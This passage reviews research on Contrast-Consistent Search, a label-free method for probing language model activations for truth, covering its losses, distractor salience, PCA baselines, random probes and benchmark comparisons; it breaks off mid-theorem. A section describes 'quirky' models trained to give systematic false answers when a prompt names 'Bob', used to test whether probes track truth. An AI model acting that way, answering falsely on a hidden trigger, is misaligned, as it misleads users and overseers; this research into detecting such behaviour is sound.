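The CCS probe was confident, but its accuracy of 52.3% is about what coin tossing would achieve with 400 test questions and the better of two labellings. The encoder activations did contain relevant information, because a probe trained with labels reached 88.8% on them. The CCS probes trained on these activations had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, so the failure was not simply due to an unlucky start.

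The decoder probe could succeed because even a small gap between the two probabilities is enough to give an answer. For example, the pair (0.41, 0.39) gives the answer yes, but its total loss is about 0.192, only slightly below the 0.20 of a probe that always outputs 0.4. A confident wrong answer has a far lower loss. If the correct answer is yes, the pair (0.01, 0.99) is wrong but has a loss of only 0.0001.

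The two probabilities in a pair can be close even when θ is long. Fry and colleagues point out that if the midpoints of the pairs vary much more than the differences within them, both members of a pair can fall on the same flat part of the sigmoid. For example, scores of 5.2 and 4.8 become probabilities of about 0.995 and 0.992, and the averaged prediction is 0.501. Scores of 0.2 and −0.2 are just as far apart but give 0.55. So the output depends partly on features that the two texts share, even though these have no bearing on the answer.

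The mismatch also casts doubt on using the loss to choose between probes. Burns and colleagues use whichever of a model's encoder or decoder generally has the lower loss. On BoolQ alone, that rule could well have selected Fry and colleagues' encoder probe, because confident outputs lower the informativeness loss.

Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing the outputs as probabilities. Their histograms cover only one dataset and one model, so they do not show how often confidence and accuracy differ. But the outputs of every linear CCS probe depend on the length of θ, which is reason enough not to interpret an output of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

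The outputs could still be useful for ranking, since making θ longer preserves their order when the pairs are consistent. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false content in language models' responses, including CCS. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 50%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, CCS averaged 56.7%, while the best detector highlighted for that model reached 75.5%. The comparison covers summaries, code and other responses very different from answers to yes-or-no questions, so it does not measure CCS on the task Burns and colleagues designed it for. But it suggests that the scores have weaknesses besides poor calibration when researchers apply CCS more widely.

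## What the two losses select when the probe is linear

CCS tends to favour salient features over equally consistent features that vary less, because a probe can reach a low loss with a short θ along directions in which the activations vary widely.

### Two equally consistent features

This example uses two perpendicular directions in activation space. Along the first, the true member of every pair lies at 1 and the false member at −1. Along the second, the activations record another feature that always differs between the two members, such as which of two proposed answers describes the more pleasant event. The member with the feature lies at 3 and the other at −3. This feature is a distractor, meaning that the probe may learn it instead of truth. The more pleasant answer is true for half of the questions, so a probe that learned the distractor would be 50% accurate.

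Let b = 0 and let θ have length one. If θ points along the truth direction, the probabilities in each pair are σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. They sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero and the total loss is σ(−1)² ≈ 0.072. If θ points along the distractor, the probabilities are σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, and the consistency loss is again zero. This probe is useless for separating true statements from false ones, but its total loss is σ(−3)² ≈ 0.0022, about 32 times lower than that of the truth probe, which separates them perfectly.

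A truth probe can match that figure by tripling the length of θ, but a distractor probe of that length would have a loss of about 15 billionths. At any equal length, the distractor probe has the lower loss. If θ could grow without limit, both probes' losses would approach zero and the objective would not rank the two features. Training favors the distractor because it starts from a θ of length one and stops after a fixed number of steps.

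If θ has a truth component a and a distractor component d, both positive, the true member of a pair scores a + 3d where the two features agree and a − 3d where they disagree. Its partner always has the opposite score, so the consistency loss is zero for every a and d, and only the informativeness loss affects training. The informativeness loss is high when a = 3d, because half of the pairs then score zero, and gradient descent moves away from this line. If a starts above 3d, d shrinks and the probe learns truth, but if a starts below 3d, a shrinks and the probe learns the distractor.

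A random starting direction in this plane falls on the truth side only if it lies within 18.4° of the truth axis, which happens about 20% of the time. In this example, keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, yields a truth probe only if all ten starts fall on the truth side. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the 20% is only illustrative, but choosing the lowest-loss run will also favour the more salient of two consistent features there.

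### Training with one loss at a time

Schouten and Bloem tested what each loss contributes by training probes with one loss removed. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and 30 random seeds, and chose five datasets on which full CCS already worked well. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, using activations from the answer word. For the last column, they kept only the consistency loss and excluded the degenerate solution in the two ways described earlier.

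| Dataset | Both losses | Informativeness only | Consistency only | Consistency only, degenerate solution excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Without the consistency loss, accuracy stays between 81% and 100%, which is surprising for a method named after consistency. Without the informativeness loss, accuracy falls to between 60% and 70%. Excluding the degenerate solution does not restore it, so the informativeness loss must do more than prevent that solution.

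The formula shows what else it does. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric version. For scores z⁺ and z⁻, the smallest of its four numbers is always the sigmoid of minus the larger score in absolute value, so

L_conf^sym = σ(−max{|z⁺|, |z⁻|})².

The informativeness loss depends only on the distance of the farther member from the boundary. If the length of θ is fixed, the loss is lowered by pointing θ along a direction in which the activations spread out. The loss does not depend on whether the two members lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A topic that gave both members a score of 3 would have the same informativeness loss, 0.002, as the distractor in the example.

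A probe trained on this loss alone can therefore learn truth only where truth is among the most salient features. Schouten and Bloem think it often is, because of how researchers build the datasets. The two members of a pair differ in little besides the contrasted feature, so that feature accounts for much of the variation, especially at the answer word. Their probes also omit the term b, so they can't call every answer false. The good results in the third column thus depend on the datasets and the form of the probe, and they don't show that consistency can be dropped elsewhere.

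To check the explanation, Schouten and Bloem compared the learned directions with the top principal components of the activations. They scaled each direction θ to length one and measured the length of its projection onto the space spanned by the first K components. This length is 1 if θ lies entirely within that space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. On the film reviews, the projection was almost zero for probes trained on the consistency loss alone and larger for full CCS. Probes trained on the informativeness loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

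This supports the idea that the informativeness loss pulls θ towards directions of high variance, but the loss doesn't measure variance itself. The sigmoid flattens out, so once a pair has a large score, increasing it further barely lowers the loss. Consider a feature that gives scores of 20 and −20 to 5% of the pairs and zero to the rest. Its variance is 5% of 400, or 20, which is 20 times that of truth in the example. But the pairs at zero each have a loss of 0.25, so the average loss is about 0.24, compared with 0.072 for truth. CCS therefore favours features that separate most pairs widely, whereas a few extreme pairs can largely determine a principal component.

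Canavan and colleagues give more recent evidence that salience matters, using Llama 3.1 8B. One of their datasets consists of political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. The predictions of CCS and PCA matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, whether the prompt asked about leaning or correctness. In a similar test on online comments, the predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the sexual explicitness labels, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

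These results fit the ±1 and ±3 example, but they are weaker evidence for its mechanism. Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is the more salient feature because the methods found it, but they did not measure the variance along each direction. The CCS losses also cannot be the only cause, since most of the other methods had the same problem, including a probe trained with labels on an easier task.

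### The same two ingredients in PCA

The baseline CRC-TPC explicitly uses the direction of greatest variance in the differences, their top principal component. It has no consistency loss, yet its average accuracy in Burns and colleagues' results is within about one percentage point of CCS's. Nora Belrose found a decomposition that helps explain this similarity.

Let v be a direction of length one, and let X = v·φ̃(x⁺) and Y = v·φ̃(x⁻) be the positions of the two members along it. Write E[·] for the average over all pairs. CRC-TPC chooses the v with the largest variance of X − Y. Normalisation makes the averages of X and Y zero, so this variance is simply the average of (X − Y)². Expanding the square gives

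Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the members lie far from zero, which is roughly what the informativeness loss rewards. The last term, −2E[XY], is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards. PCA on the differences therefore has a counterpart to each loss, though not by design.

For the truth direction in the example, X and Y are always 1 and −1 in some order, so the first part is 1 + 1 = 2, the second is also 2, and the total is 4. For the distractor, both parts are 18 and the total is 36, so CRC-TPC selects the distractor over the truth direction, as CCS does. For a shared feature with X = Y = ±3, the first part is 18 and the second is −18, so the total is zero.

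Unlike the consistency loss, the second part gives little weight to agreement where the scores hardly vary. For the nearly flat direction, with scores between −0.02 and 0.02, it is at most 0.0008.

However, high variance can also make up for poor consistency in PCA. Suppose that along some direction x⁺ is 5 or −5 equally often and x⁻ is always 0. X and Y are unrelated, so the second part is zero, but the variance of X − Y is 25, well above the 4 for truth. With a θ of length one, CCS assigns probabilities of about 0.5 to x⁻ and either 0.99 or 0.01 to x⁺, so the consistency loss alone is about 0.24. Truth has a total loss of only 0.072, so CCS would select truth, while CRC-TPC would select the other direction.

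Belrose and others at EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a matrix version of the decomposition in 2024 and used it to build a method called VINC-S, which weights each part separately and adds two optional terms. One term favors directions that give paraphrases of a statement similar scores, and the other uses labels. A single matrix calculation finds the best direction, so the method doesn't need a random start.

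EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 tasks, using models it had trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". The probes were trained on easy "Alice" questions and tested on harder "Bob" ones. EleutherAI had suspected that the variance term was useless because nothing about truth requires it, but the term turned out to be important. The negation-consistency term was harmful on average across all layers. With one type of paraphrase, the best settings averaged an AUROC of 64.8%, compared with 61.1% for an equal mixture of the two parts and 63% for a method based on labels.

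These differences are small, and EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The contrast pairs also contained an answer token that the models had not seen in that position during their special training. As in the ablations, variance contributed more than consistency. But truth may have been salient enough in both experiments for a search for variance to help, so these results don't show that variance is a sign of truth.

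### Midpoints and displacements

Fry and colleagues proposed another approximation to CCS, which they call the midpoint-displacement loss. The displacement is the difference between the two activations in a pair, and the midpoint is half their sum. Since widely varying midpoints can push both members onto the same flat part of the sigmoid, CCS should look for a compromise between wide displacements and nearly constant midpoints. For a direction of length one, Fry and colleagues write this as

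L_MD = λ·E[(X + Y)²] − (1 − λ)·E[(X − Y)²],

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. At λ = 0, minimising the loss means maximising the variance of the differences, which is exactly CRC-TPC. At λ = 1, only the sums count, and the loss asks for consistency without regard to size.

Fry and colleagues varied λ to find the CRC-TPC direction closest to their 20 CCS probes. The best value always lay between 0.90 and 0.99. At the best values, the average cosine similarity to the CCS probes was 0.63, compared with 0.78 among the CCS probes themselves and 0.17 for PCA. The 0.63 somewhat overstates the similarity because λ was chosen to maximise it. Even so, the gap shows that CCS and CRC-TPC usually find different directions, although their formulas contain similar terms.

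At first sight, such a high λ seems to contradict the evidence that CCS is drawn to salient directions. Expanding the squares makes the apparent conflict sharper:

L_MD = (2λ − 1)(E[X²] + E[Y²]) + 2E[XY].

When λ is above one half, the first term penalises variance instead of rewarding it. The second term can more than offset this penalty, and always does for a perfectly consistent direction. In that case X = −Y, so the sums are zero and the loss reduces to −(1 − λ)·E[(X − Y)²]. In the example, the distractor therefore has a lower loss than truth at every λ below 1. At λ = 0.98, the loss is −0.72 for the distractor and −0.08 for truth.

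High-dimensional activations contain many such directions. Fry and colleagues trained on 600 questions, and they use a size of 1,024 entries when comparing their results with random directions. If each activation has that size, the midpoints of all 600 training pairs project to zero in at least 425 dimensions. Among these directions, a λ of 0.98 selects the one with the widest displacement. A high λ therefore gives consistency priority and leaves salience to decide among the consistent directions. This agrees with the film-review measurements, in which CCS overlapped with the top principal components more than the consistency loss alone did, but less than the informativeness loss alone.

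A probe that resembles CCS does not necessarily find truth. When Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the λ with the best training accuracy, average test accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. The chosen values were often close to 0 or 1, so no single balance between midpoints and displacements worked best in every case.

### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem propose to judge consistency in relation to the variance of the data. They want the sums φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻) to vary little along a direction compared with the activations themselves, a property that they call relative contrast consistency. One way to measure it is the ratio

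R = E[(X + Y)²] / (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 1 + 2E[XY] / (E[X²] + E[Y²]).

R is 0 when the members of every pair are equal and opposite, 1 when their positions are unrelated, and 2 when they are identical. Multiplying X and Y by ten leaves R unchanged, so R does not depend on how much the data vary along a direction.

Burns and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem with variance. They point out that stretching a direction in a network's activation space doesn't change the network's behaviour if the later layers compensate. The variance along a direction therefore depends partly on how the network happens to scale its features. Their second clustering method, bimodal salience search, avoids this problem by also using a ratio. It splits the differences into two groups at zero and looks for the direction in which the spread within the groups is smallest relative to the total spread. Burns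 and colleagues designed this ratio to find well-separated clusters, whereas R measures consistency.

In the original example, truth, the distractor and any mixture of the two directions all have R = 0, so the ratio removes the distractor's advantage without favouring truth. The ratio can help when the distractor is less consistent than truth. Suppose that a shared feature shifts both members of each pair by 1 or by −1 along the distractor direction. The scores are then 4 and −2, or 2 and −4, and the distractor's R rises to 0.2, so the ratio favours truth. CCS still favours the distractor, despite its inconsistency, because it is salient. With a θ of length one and the symmetric informativeness loss, the distractor's total loss is about 0.011, of which 0.010 is consistency loss, and truth's is 0.072.

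If truth is less consistent than the distractor, the ratio favours the distractor. Models' credences may well violate the negation rule to some extent, and a superficial feature of the wording could easily be more consistent than the model's judgement of truth.

### Finding the direction by matrix calculation

Relative contrast consistency also turns finding the best direction into an eigenproblem. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector that M simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. If M is symmetric, the unit vector v with the largest value of v·Mv is an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Standard software computes it directly, so the result doesn't depend on a random start, a learning rate or the number of training steps.

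Schouten and Bloem formulate two such problems. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) minimises R. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) uses subtraction instead of division:

E[(X + Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 2E[XY].

This is also the midpoint-displacement loss at λ = ½, where the variance term disappears. DRC therefore keeps the part of CRC-TPC that corresponds to consistency and drops the part that rewards variance itself. Salience still matters, because only the ratio makes consistency independent of scale. In the example, 2E[XY] is −2 for truth and −18 for the distractor, so DRC, which minimizes this value, selects the distractor.

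When data are scarce, the ratio can fail to distinguish between directions. As counted earlier, 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions can leave a 599-dimensional space of directions for which the two scores in every pair are exactly equal and opposite, and some scores are nonzero. Each of these directions has R = 0 on the training set, whatever answers it gives. RRC therefore needs more pairs than dimensions, or an additional constraint. DRC is less prone to this problem because it also takes the size of the scores into account.

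The table compares both methods with CCS on Llama-2-7b and gives the lowest, median and highest accuracy of CCS over 30 seeds. Schouten and Bloem took activations from either the answer word or the full stop after it. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other, and COPA is the task of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Dataset and token | CCS lowest | CCS median | CCS highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
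|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, answer | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |

DRC and RRC match the accuracy of CCS almost exactly where CCS gives nearly the same result with every seed. Where CCS accuracy varies widely between seeds, theirs falls between its extremes. On SNLI, they avoid the worst CCS runs but score below the CCS median.

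CRC-TPC differs most clearly from the other methods in the full-stop rows, where its accuracy is close to chance on three datasets that CCS, DRC and RRC handle well. The information is in the differences, but not in their first principal component. The second component reaches 97% on the cities data, and the fourth reaches 94% on the comparisons. Schouten and Bloem suggest that the top component has high overall variance without being contrast-consistent, like the direction where x⁺ is ±5 and x⁻ is 0. On these data, the variance term makes CRC-TPC choose the wrong direction, which is the opposite of what EleutherAI found. The two tests are hard to compare, since EleutherAI measured transfer to prompts that made models answer falsely, while the table reports accuracy on the same kind of data as the training set.

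The direction that separates true from false activations can differ from the line between the two members of a pair. The first is useful for classification and the second for changing a model's behaviour. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find them separately, by looking for low variance in the sums and high variance in the differences. They acknowledge that their eigenproblem cannot do this, because both searches have the same eigenvectors in opposite order and so return the same direction.

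The eigenvectors in DRC are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the members of a pair vary in opposite directions along its eigenvector. If the signs are arranged so that a large positive value means strong contrast, the first eigenvalue should stand well above the rest when a dataset isolates one feature, as it does on the Amazon reviews. On SNLI the values decline more gradually, and Schouten and Bloem found such flatter patterns in the datasets on which CCS depended heavily on the seed. Several directions then satisfy the two losses to a similar degree, so different seeds can lead to different features. When Schouten and Bloem deliberately varied both truth and negation, they needed several eigenvectors to capture the two.

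A dominant eigenvalue is evidence that the pairs differ mainly in one feature, but it doesn't show which one. On COPA, the top eigenvector mostly tracked whether an answer described a good or bad event.

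## How much of the accuracy comes from the losses

On ordinary prompts, the two losses explain little of CCS's accuracy, because simpler methods that use the same contrast pairs come within about one percentage point of it on average. Burns and colleagues originally tested two of these methods. Later researchers compared CCS with random probes, probes trained on labels, and newer label-free methods.

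### The original tests

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, finding the topic of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the ending of a story. T0's training data included nine of the ten datasets, so the averages cover only the other five models. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across prompt wordings.

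| Method | Labels used in training | Mean accuracy | Deviation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | no | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CRC-TPC | no | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CRC-BSS | no | 70.2 | 3.7 |
| CCS | no | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The zero-shot method picks the option to which the model's output gives the higher probability. Calibration shifts the threshold until each option is chosen half of the time, which suits balanced datasets. CRC-BSS, the bimodal salience search described earlier, looks for two well-separated clusters in the differences. Logistic regression fits a linear probe to the correct labels and serves as a ceiling.

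If activations hold correct information that the output lacks, a probe should be able to beat the output. CCS beat the calibrated output by 4.0 points on average, but much of that lead came from T5, where it was 12.7 points ahead. Without T5, the average lead falls to just under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS was 2.2 points behind. CCS scored 21.2 points above 50% accuracy, while logistic regression, a linear probe trained with labels, scored 33.7 points above it. CCS therefore recovered about 63% of the labelled probe's gain.

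Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by opening each prompt with absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should give more false answers, while an internal representation of truth should stay the same. The prefix had a large effect only on UnifiedQA, where calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

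This is what the truth hypothesis predicts, but there are two reasons for caution. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the model's output may have become less accurate because the prompt was unusual, not because the model imitated falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. The figures above are for the encoder, and with decoder activations CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. With encoder activations, the misleading prefix did little harm to the other methods either: CRC-BSS rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, and CRC-TPC fell from 78.8% to 76.7%. The robustness therefore seems to come from the encoder activations rather than from CCS.

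A test on DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version trained only to fill in missing words and placed the answer in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the last token was unlikely to be informative. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method based on that output. The task was to recognise a review's sentiment, so the result shows that the activations contain information about sentiment that the output lacks, but it is weaker evidence about factual truth.

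If the hypothesis is right, one direction should also work for every task. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, accuracy was often close to that of a probe trained on the test task. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% average without transfer. A single probe trained on all ten datasets averaged 71.5%. These results would be hard to explain if the probe had learned only a quirk of one dataset or a preference for one label word.

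However, features other than truth could also transfer. A direction that represented how well an answer fits the preceding text, or which answer most people would give, would also separate right answers from wrong ones in all ten datasets. The test was also lenient. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset and chose the better of the two labellings for each test set, so only the direction had to transfer.

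CCS sometimes did well even when trained on a single contrast pair, though the results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is easy to find. It also suggests that CCS does not find the direction through consistency, because training on one pair cannot select for a direction that is consistent across many questions. Labels did help somewhat, since the training pair for each model and dataset used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

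### The same pairs without the losses

CRC-TPC and CRC-BSS use the same normalised pairs as CCS but minimise neither loss. CCS is one point more accurate than both, but Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at most at about 0.8 points, so the difference is barely larger than the sampling error.

Scott Emmons concluded in 2023 that contrast pairs drive most of the performance. He used slightly different baseline figures, 69.2% for CRC-TPC and 69.8% for CRC-BSS, which are 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues write that their experiments largely agree with him. His percentages overstate the baselines' relative performance a little, because random guessing would reach 70% of the accuracy of CCS. The baselines in the table achieve about 95% of what CCS does if only the percentage points above 50% are counted, and the calibrated output achieves 81%.

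Leaving out T0 also helps CRC-TPC, which scored 65.3% on that model, far below CCS's 77.6%. The five-model average excludes T0 because training on the test data had inflated its zero-shot accuracy, but that is a weaker reason to exclude it when comparing two probing methods. With T0 included, the averages are 72.3% for CCS, 71.6% for CRC-BSS and 69.3% for CRC-TPC. CRC-BSS is still within a point of CCS, but the top principal component is a less reliable substitute for CCS than the five-model average suggests.

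Emmons suspected that even the remaining gap might not come from the losses. CCS learns the number b, whereas both baselines set their threshold at zero, and a better threshold could account for a point or so of accuracy. But b drops out of the final answer of a linear CCS probe, as shown earlier, so CCS also classifies by whether a difference is above or below zero. Learning b can therefore affect accuracy only by changing the θ that training arrives at. Emmons proposed to settle the question with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

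The near tie shows that the particular losses in CCS are not necessary for most of its accuracy. Consistency may still matter, because the variance that CRC-TPC maximises includes a term that rewards opposite scores within a pair. The CCS losses are also not necessary for most of the improvement in stability across prompts. CCS reduced the deviation between prompts from 6.1 to 3.2 points, and the two baselines achieved roughly 70% and 80% of that reduction.

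Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means, which groups the differences around two centres, did as well as CCS or better at the layers tested. At the layer used for the main experiments, the results of PCA and k-means also varied less between seeds. Farquhar and colleagues reported every seed, which put CCS at some disadvantage, but they also dropped some datasets on which CCS had originally done poorly, which favoured it.

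On one topic-classification task with T5, all the label-free methods performed at about chance, although logistic regression could separate the answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was present but not salient enough for the label-free methods to find. However, they measured logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, where a labelled probe with thousands of weights can score highly by memorising.

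### Agreement between CCS and PCA

Similar averages could conceal different answers, so Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer to the same question. If two methods have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. In every combination of model and dataset, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect.

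However, even two probes that had both found truth would agree more often than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes independence. Both methods use the same activations, so they will tend to fail on the same questions, where the language model itself is mistaken or the question is unclear. The result is evidence that CCS and PCA often pick up the same feature, but it doesn't show which feature. It is also compatible with the finding by Fry and others that the two methods usually find rather different directions, because different directions can give the same answers.

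### Random and orthogonal probes

In 2023, Fabien Roger tested how much of the accuracy requires training. He scored untrained CCS probes with random weights in the usual way, using whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged about 75%. Trained CCS probes and probes trained with labels both did better than random ones, but the margin for CCS was not huge. The usual comparison with 50% therefore overstates how much the training contributes, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted random probes as their lower baseline.

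A simple model shows what an average of 75% implies. Suppose that the difference between the two activations of each pair is either Δ or −Δ, depending on the correct answer, plus noise spread evenly over many directions. Let r be the length of Δ divided by the typical length of the noise. The average accuracy of a random direction, with the better labelling, is then

½ + arctan(r)/π.

This equals 75% when r = 1, so the correct answer accounts for half of the variation in the differences. The other half is divided among thousands of directions, so almost any method that identifies directions of high variation will find Δ. Real noise is not spread evenly, so the calculation is only a guide. But it explains how a loss function can add so little when contrast pairs are used, since the subtraction has already removed most of what is unrelated to the answer.

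Roger also measured the CCS loss on questions the probe had not seen in training. It was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes had overfitted their training data and often gave both members of a new pair a high probability, or both a low one. The answers could still be right because they depend only on which probability is higher. CCS was therefore accurate on questions where its outputs clearly broke the consistency rule, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS is accurate because it satisfies the rule.

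Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by using a procedure Nora Belrose had suggested. He trained one probe per round, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On most datasets, more than 20 perpendicular directions did about as well as the one CCS finds first.

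Roger saw these directions as separate candidates for what the model believes. Combinations of them often work too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are about a million combinations, and picking one takes 20 bits of information that the CCS loss does not provide.

The objection to this reading is that the directions may all carry the same feature. For example, suppose an activation has three entries, and is (1, 1, 1) for a true text and (−1, −1, −1) for a false one. Each entry is a perfect probe by itself, and the three directions are perpendicular, but they all carry the same information. If a model stores truth redundantly in this way, it doesn't matter which of these probes CCS finds.

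Another of Roger's results fits the redundant picture. He subtracted the average activation of false texts from that of true texts and removed the resulting direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50%. In the example with three entries, the direction is (1, 1, 1), and removing it leaves only zeros. This is weak evidence about language models in particular, because the same thing happens with many kinds of data. Once two groups have the same mean, a linear classifier usually has little left to separate them by.

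High accuracy doesn't show whether the probes have found many features or one redundant feature. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, even if one tracks truth and the other tracks common opinion. Those two would differ only on questions where common opinion is wrong. The results from random probes make redundancy more plausible, though. If an average random direction already reaches 75%, many perpendicular directions should do well even if they don't each represent a separate belief.

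### Models trained to make errors

Emmons's proposal to compare the methods by AUROC can be checked against *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which introduced the models mentioned earlier that make errors when the prompt contains "Bob". The errors follow a rule, so in addition problems, for example, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. The main test again trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and evaluated them on hard "Bob" ones, so a probe had to keep tracking the truth when the model's output did not.

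Each method is scored by how much of the AUROC gap between two reference probes it recovers. The probe trained on Bob's wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.53, and the one trained on Alice's correct labels had 0.87. CCS and CRC-TPC each recovered 54% of this gap, while logistic regression on the same contrast pairs recovered 75%. CCS therefore had no advantage over the principal component on this measure, which doesn't depend on a classification threshold.

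Training on all the questions, including hard ones that nobody can label, lowered the share recovered to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC-TPC, even though methods that need no labels should benefit from the extra data. CCS was designed for this kind of mixed data, but its losses did worse on it than PCA. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* concludes that the two methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

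In these tests, CCS rarely switched to predicting Bob's errors, and its performance on the training questions was a good guide to how it would do on Bob's. Labelled probes were more accurate on average but less predictable, especially in later layers. CRC-TPC behaved like CCS in both respects, so this advantage probably comes from the contrast pairs or from training without labels, not from the CCS losses.

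### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The experiments up to 2023 used models that are now old, and more recent comparisons put CCS well behind other methods. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a label-free method. ICM searches for answers to a whole dataset that follow simple logical rules and that let the language model predict each answer from all the others. It then fine-tunes the model on those answers. They compared ICM with CCS on three tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and deciding which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning on the benchmark's correct labels or, for Alpaca,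 on human annotators' labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues chose the best layer and the better labelling for CCS, and both choices require labels. On the 933 comparisons in their Alpaca test set, random guessing with the better labelling would average about 51%, and picking the best of many layers would raise this further. CCS's score of 53% on Alpaca is therefore hardly distinguishable from guessing.

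The gap between CCS and ICM reflects both their objectives and what they train, because ICM changes the language model's weights while CCS trains a linear probe on a frozen model. Some of the knowledge that fine-tuning brings out may not lie along any single direction in the activations. CCS's result on TruthfulQA is still poor, because a method meant to find what a model knows, rather than what people commonly say, should do well on those questions.

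Logical consistency also plays a limited part in ICM. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the rules were essential because without them the search almost always gave every item the same label. They consider the mutual predictability of the answers more important than the rules. Like the informativeness loss in CCS, the rules mainly exclude a degenerate solution.

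The broadest recent comparison is *OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, in which CCS scored not far above chance on one small Llama model. Li and colleagues built the benchmark from 17 datasets, ranging from trivia questions to code and software tool use, and ran it in full on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was correct, so its mistakes affect the scores. Some detectors need only the text of a response, others need its probabilities, and others, including CCS, need the model's internal activations. Li and colleagues found that greater access to the model raises the best achievable score but does not guarantee a robust improvement.

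CCS may score low on such tasks partly because well-matched pairs are hard to construct for them. A summary or a computer program has no obvious opposite, as "yes" does, so researchers have to form the pair by adding something to the response, such as a statement that it is correct or incorrect. If most of the accuracy of CCS comes from well-matched pairs, it should be less accurate on these tasks, however well the losses are minimised.

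## Why any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both losses

Even when the pairs are perfectly matched, the two losses don't determine which feature a probe will learn. They compare the probe's two outputs for the same question, and neither uses the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues prove in two theorems that any division of the questions into two groups can satisfy the losses as well as the correct division does.

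In the theorems, a probe is any function that assigns each text a probability. The CCS probe is linear, so it can represent only some of these functions, and much of the later debate is about what information a linear probe can recover from a language model's activations.

### Zero loss for any feature

Theorem 1 starts from any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could record the right answer, the topic or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

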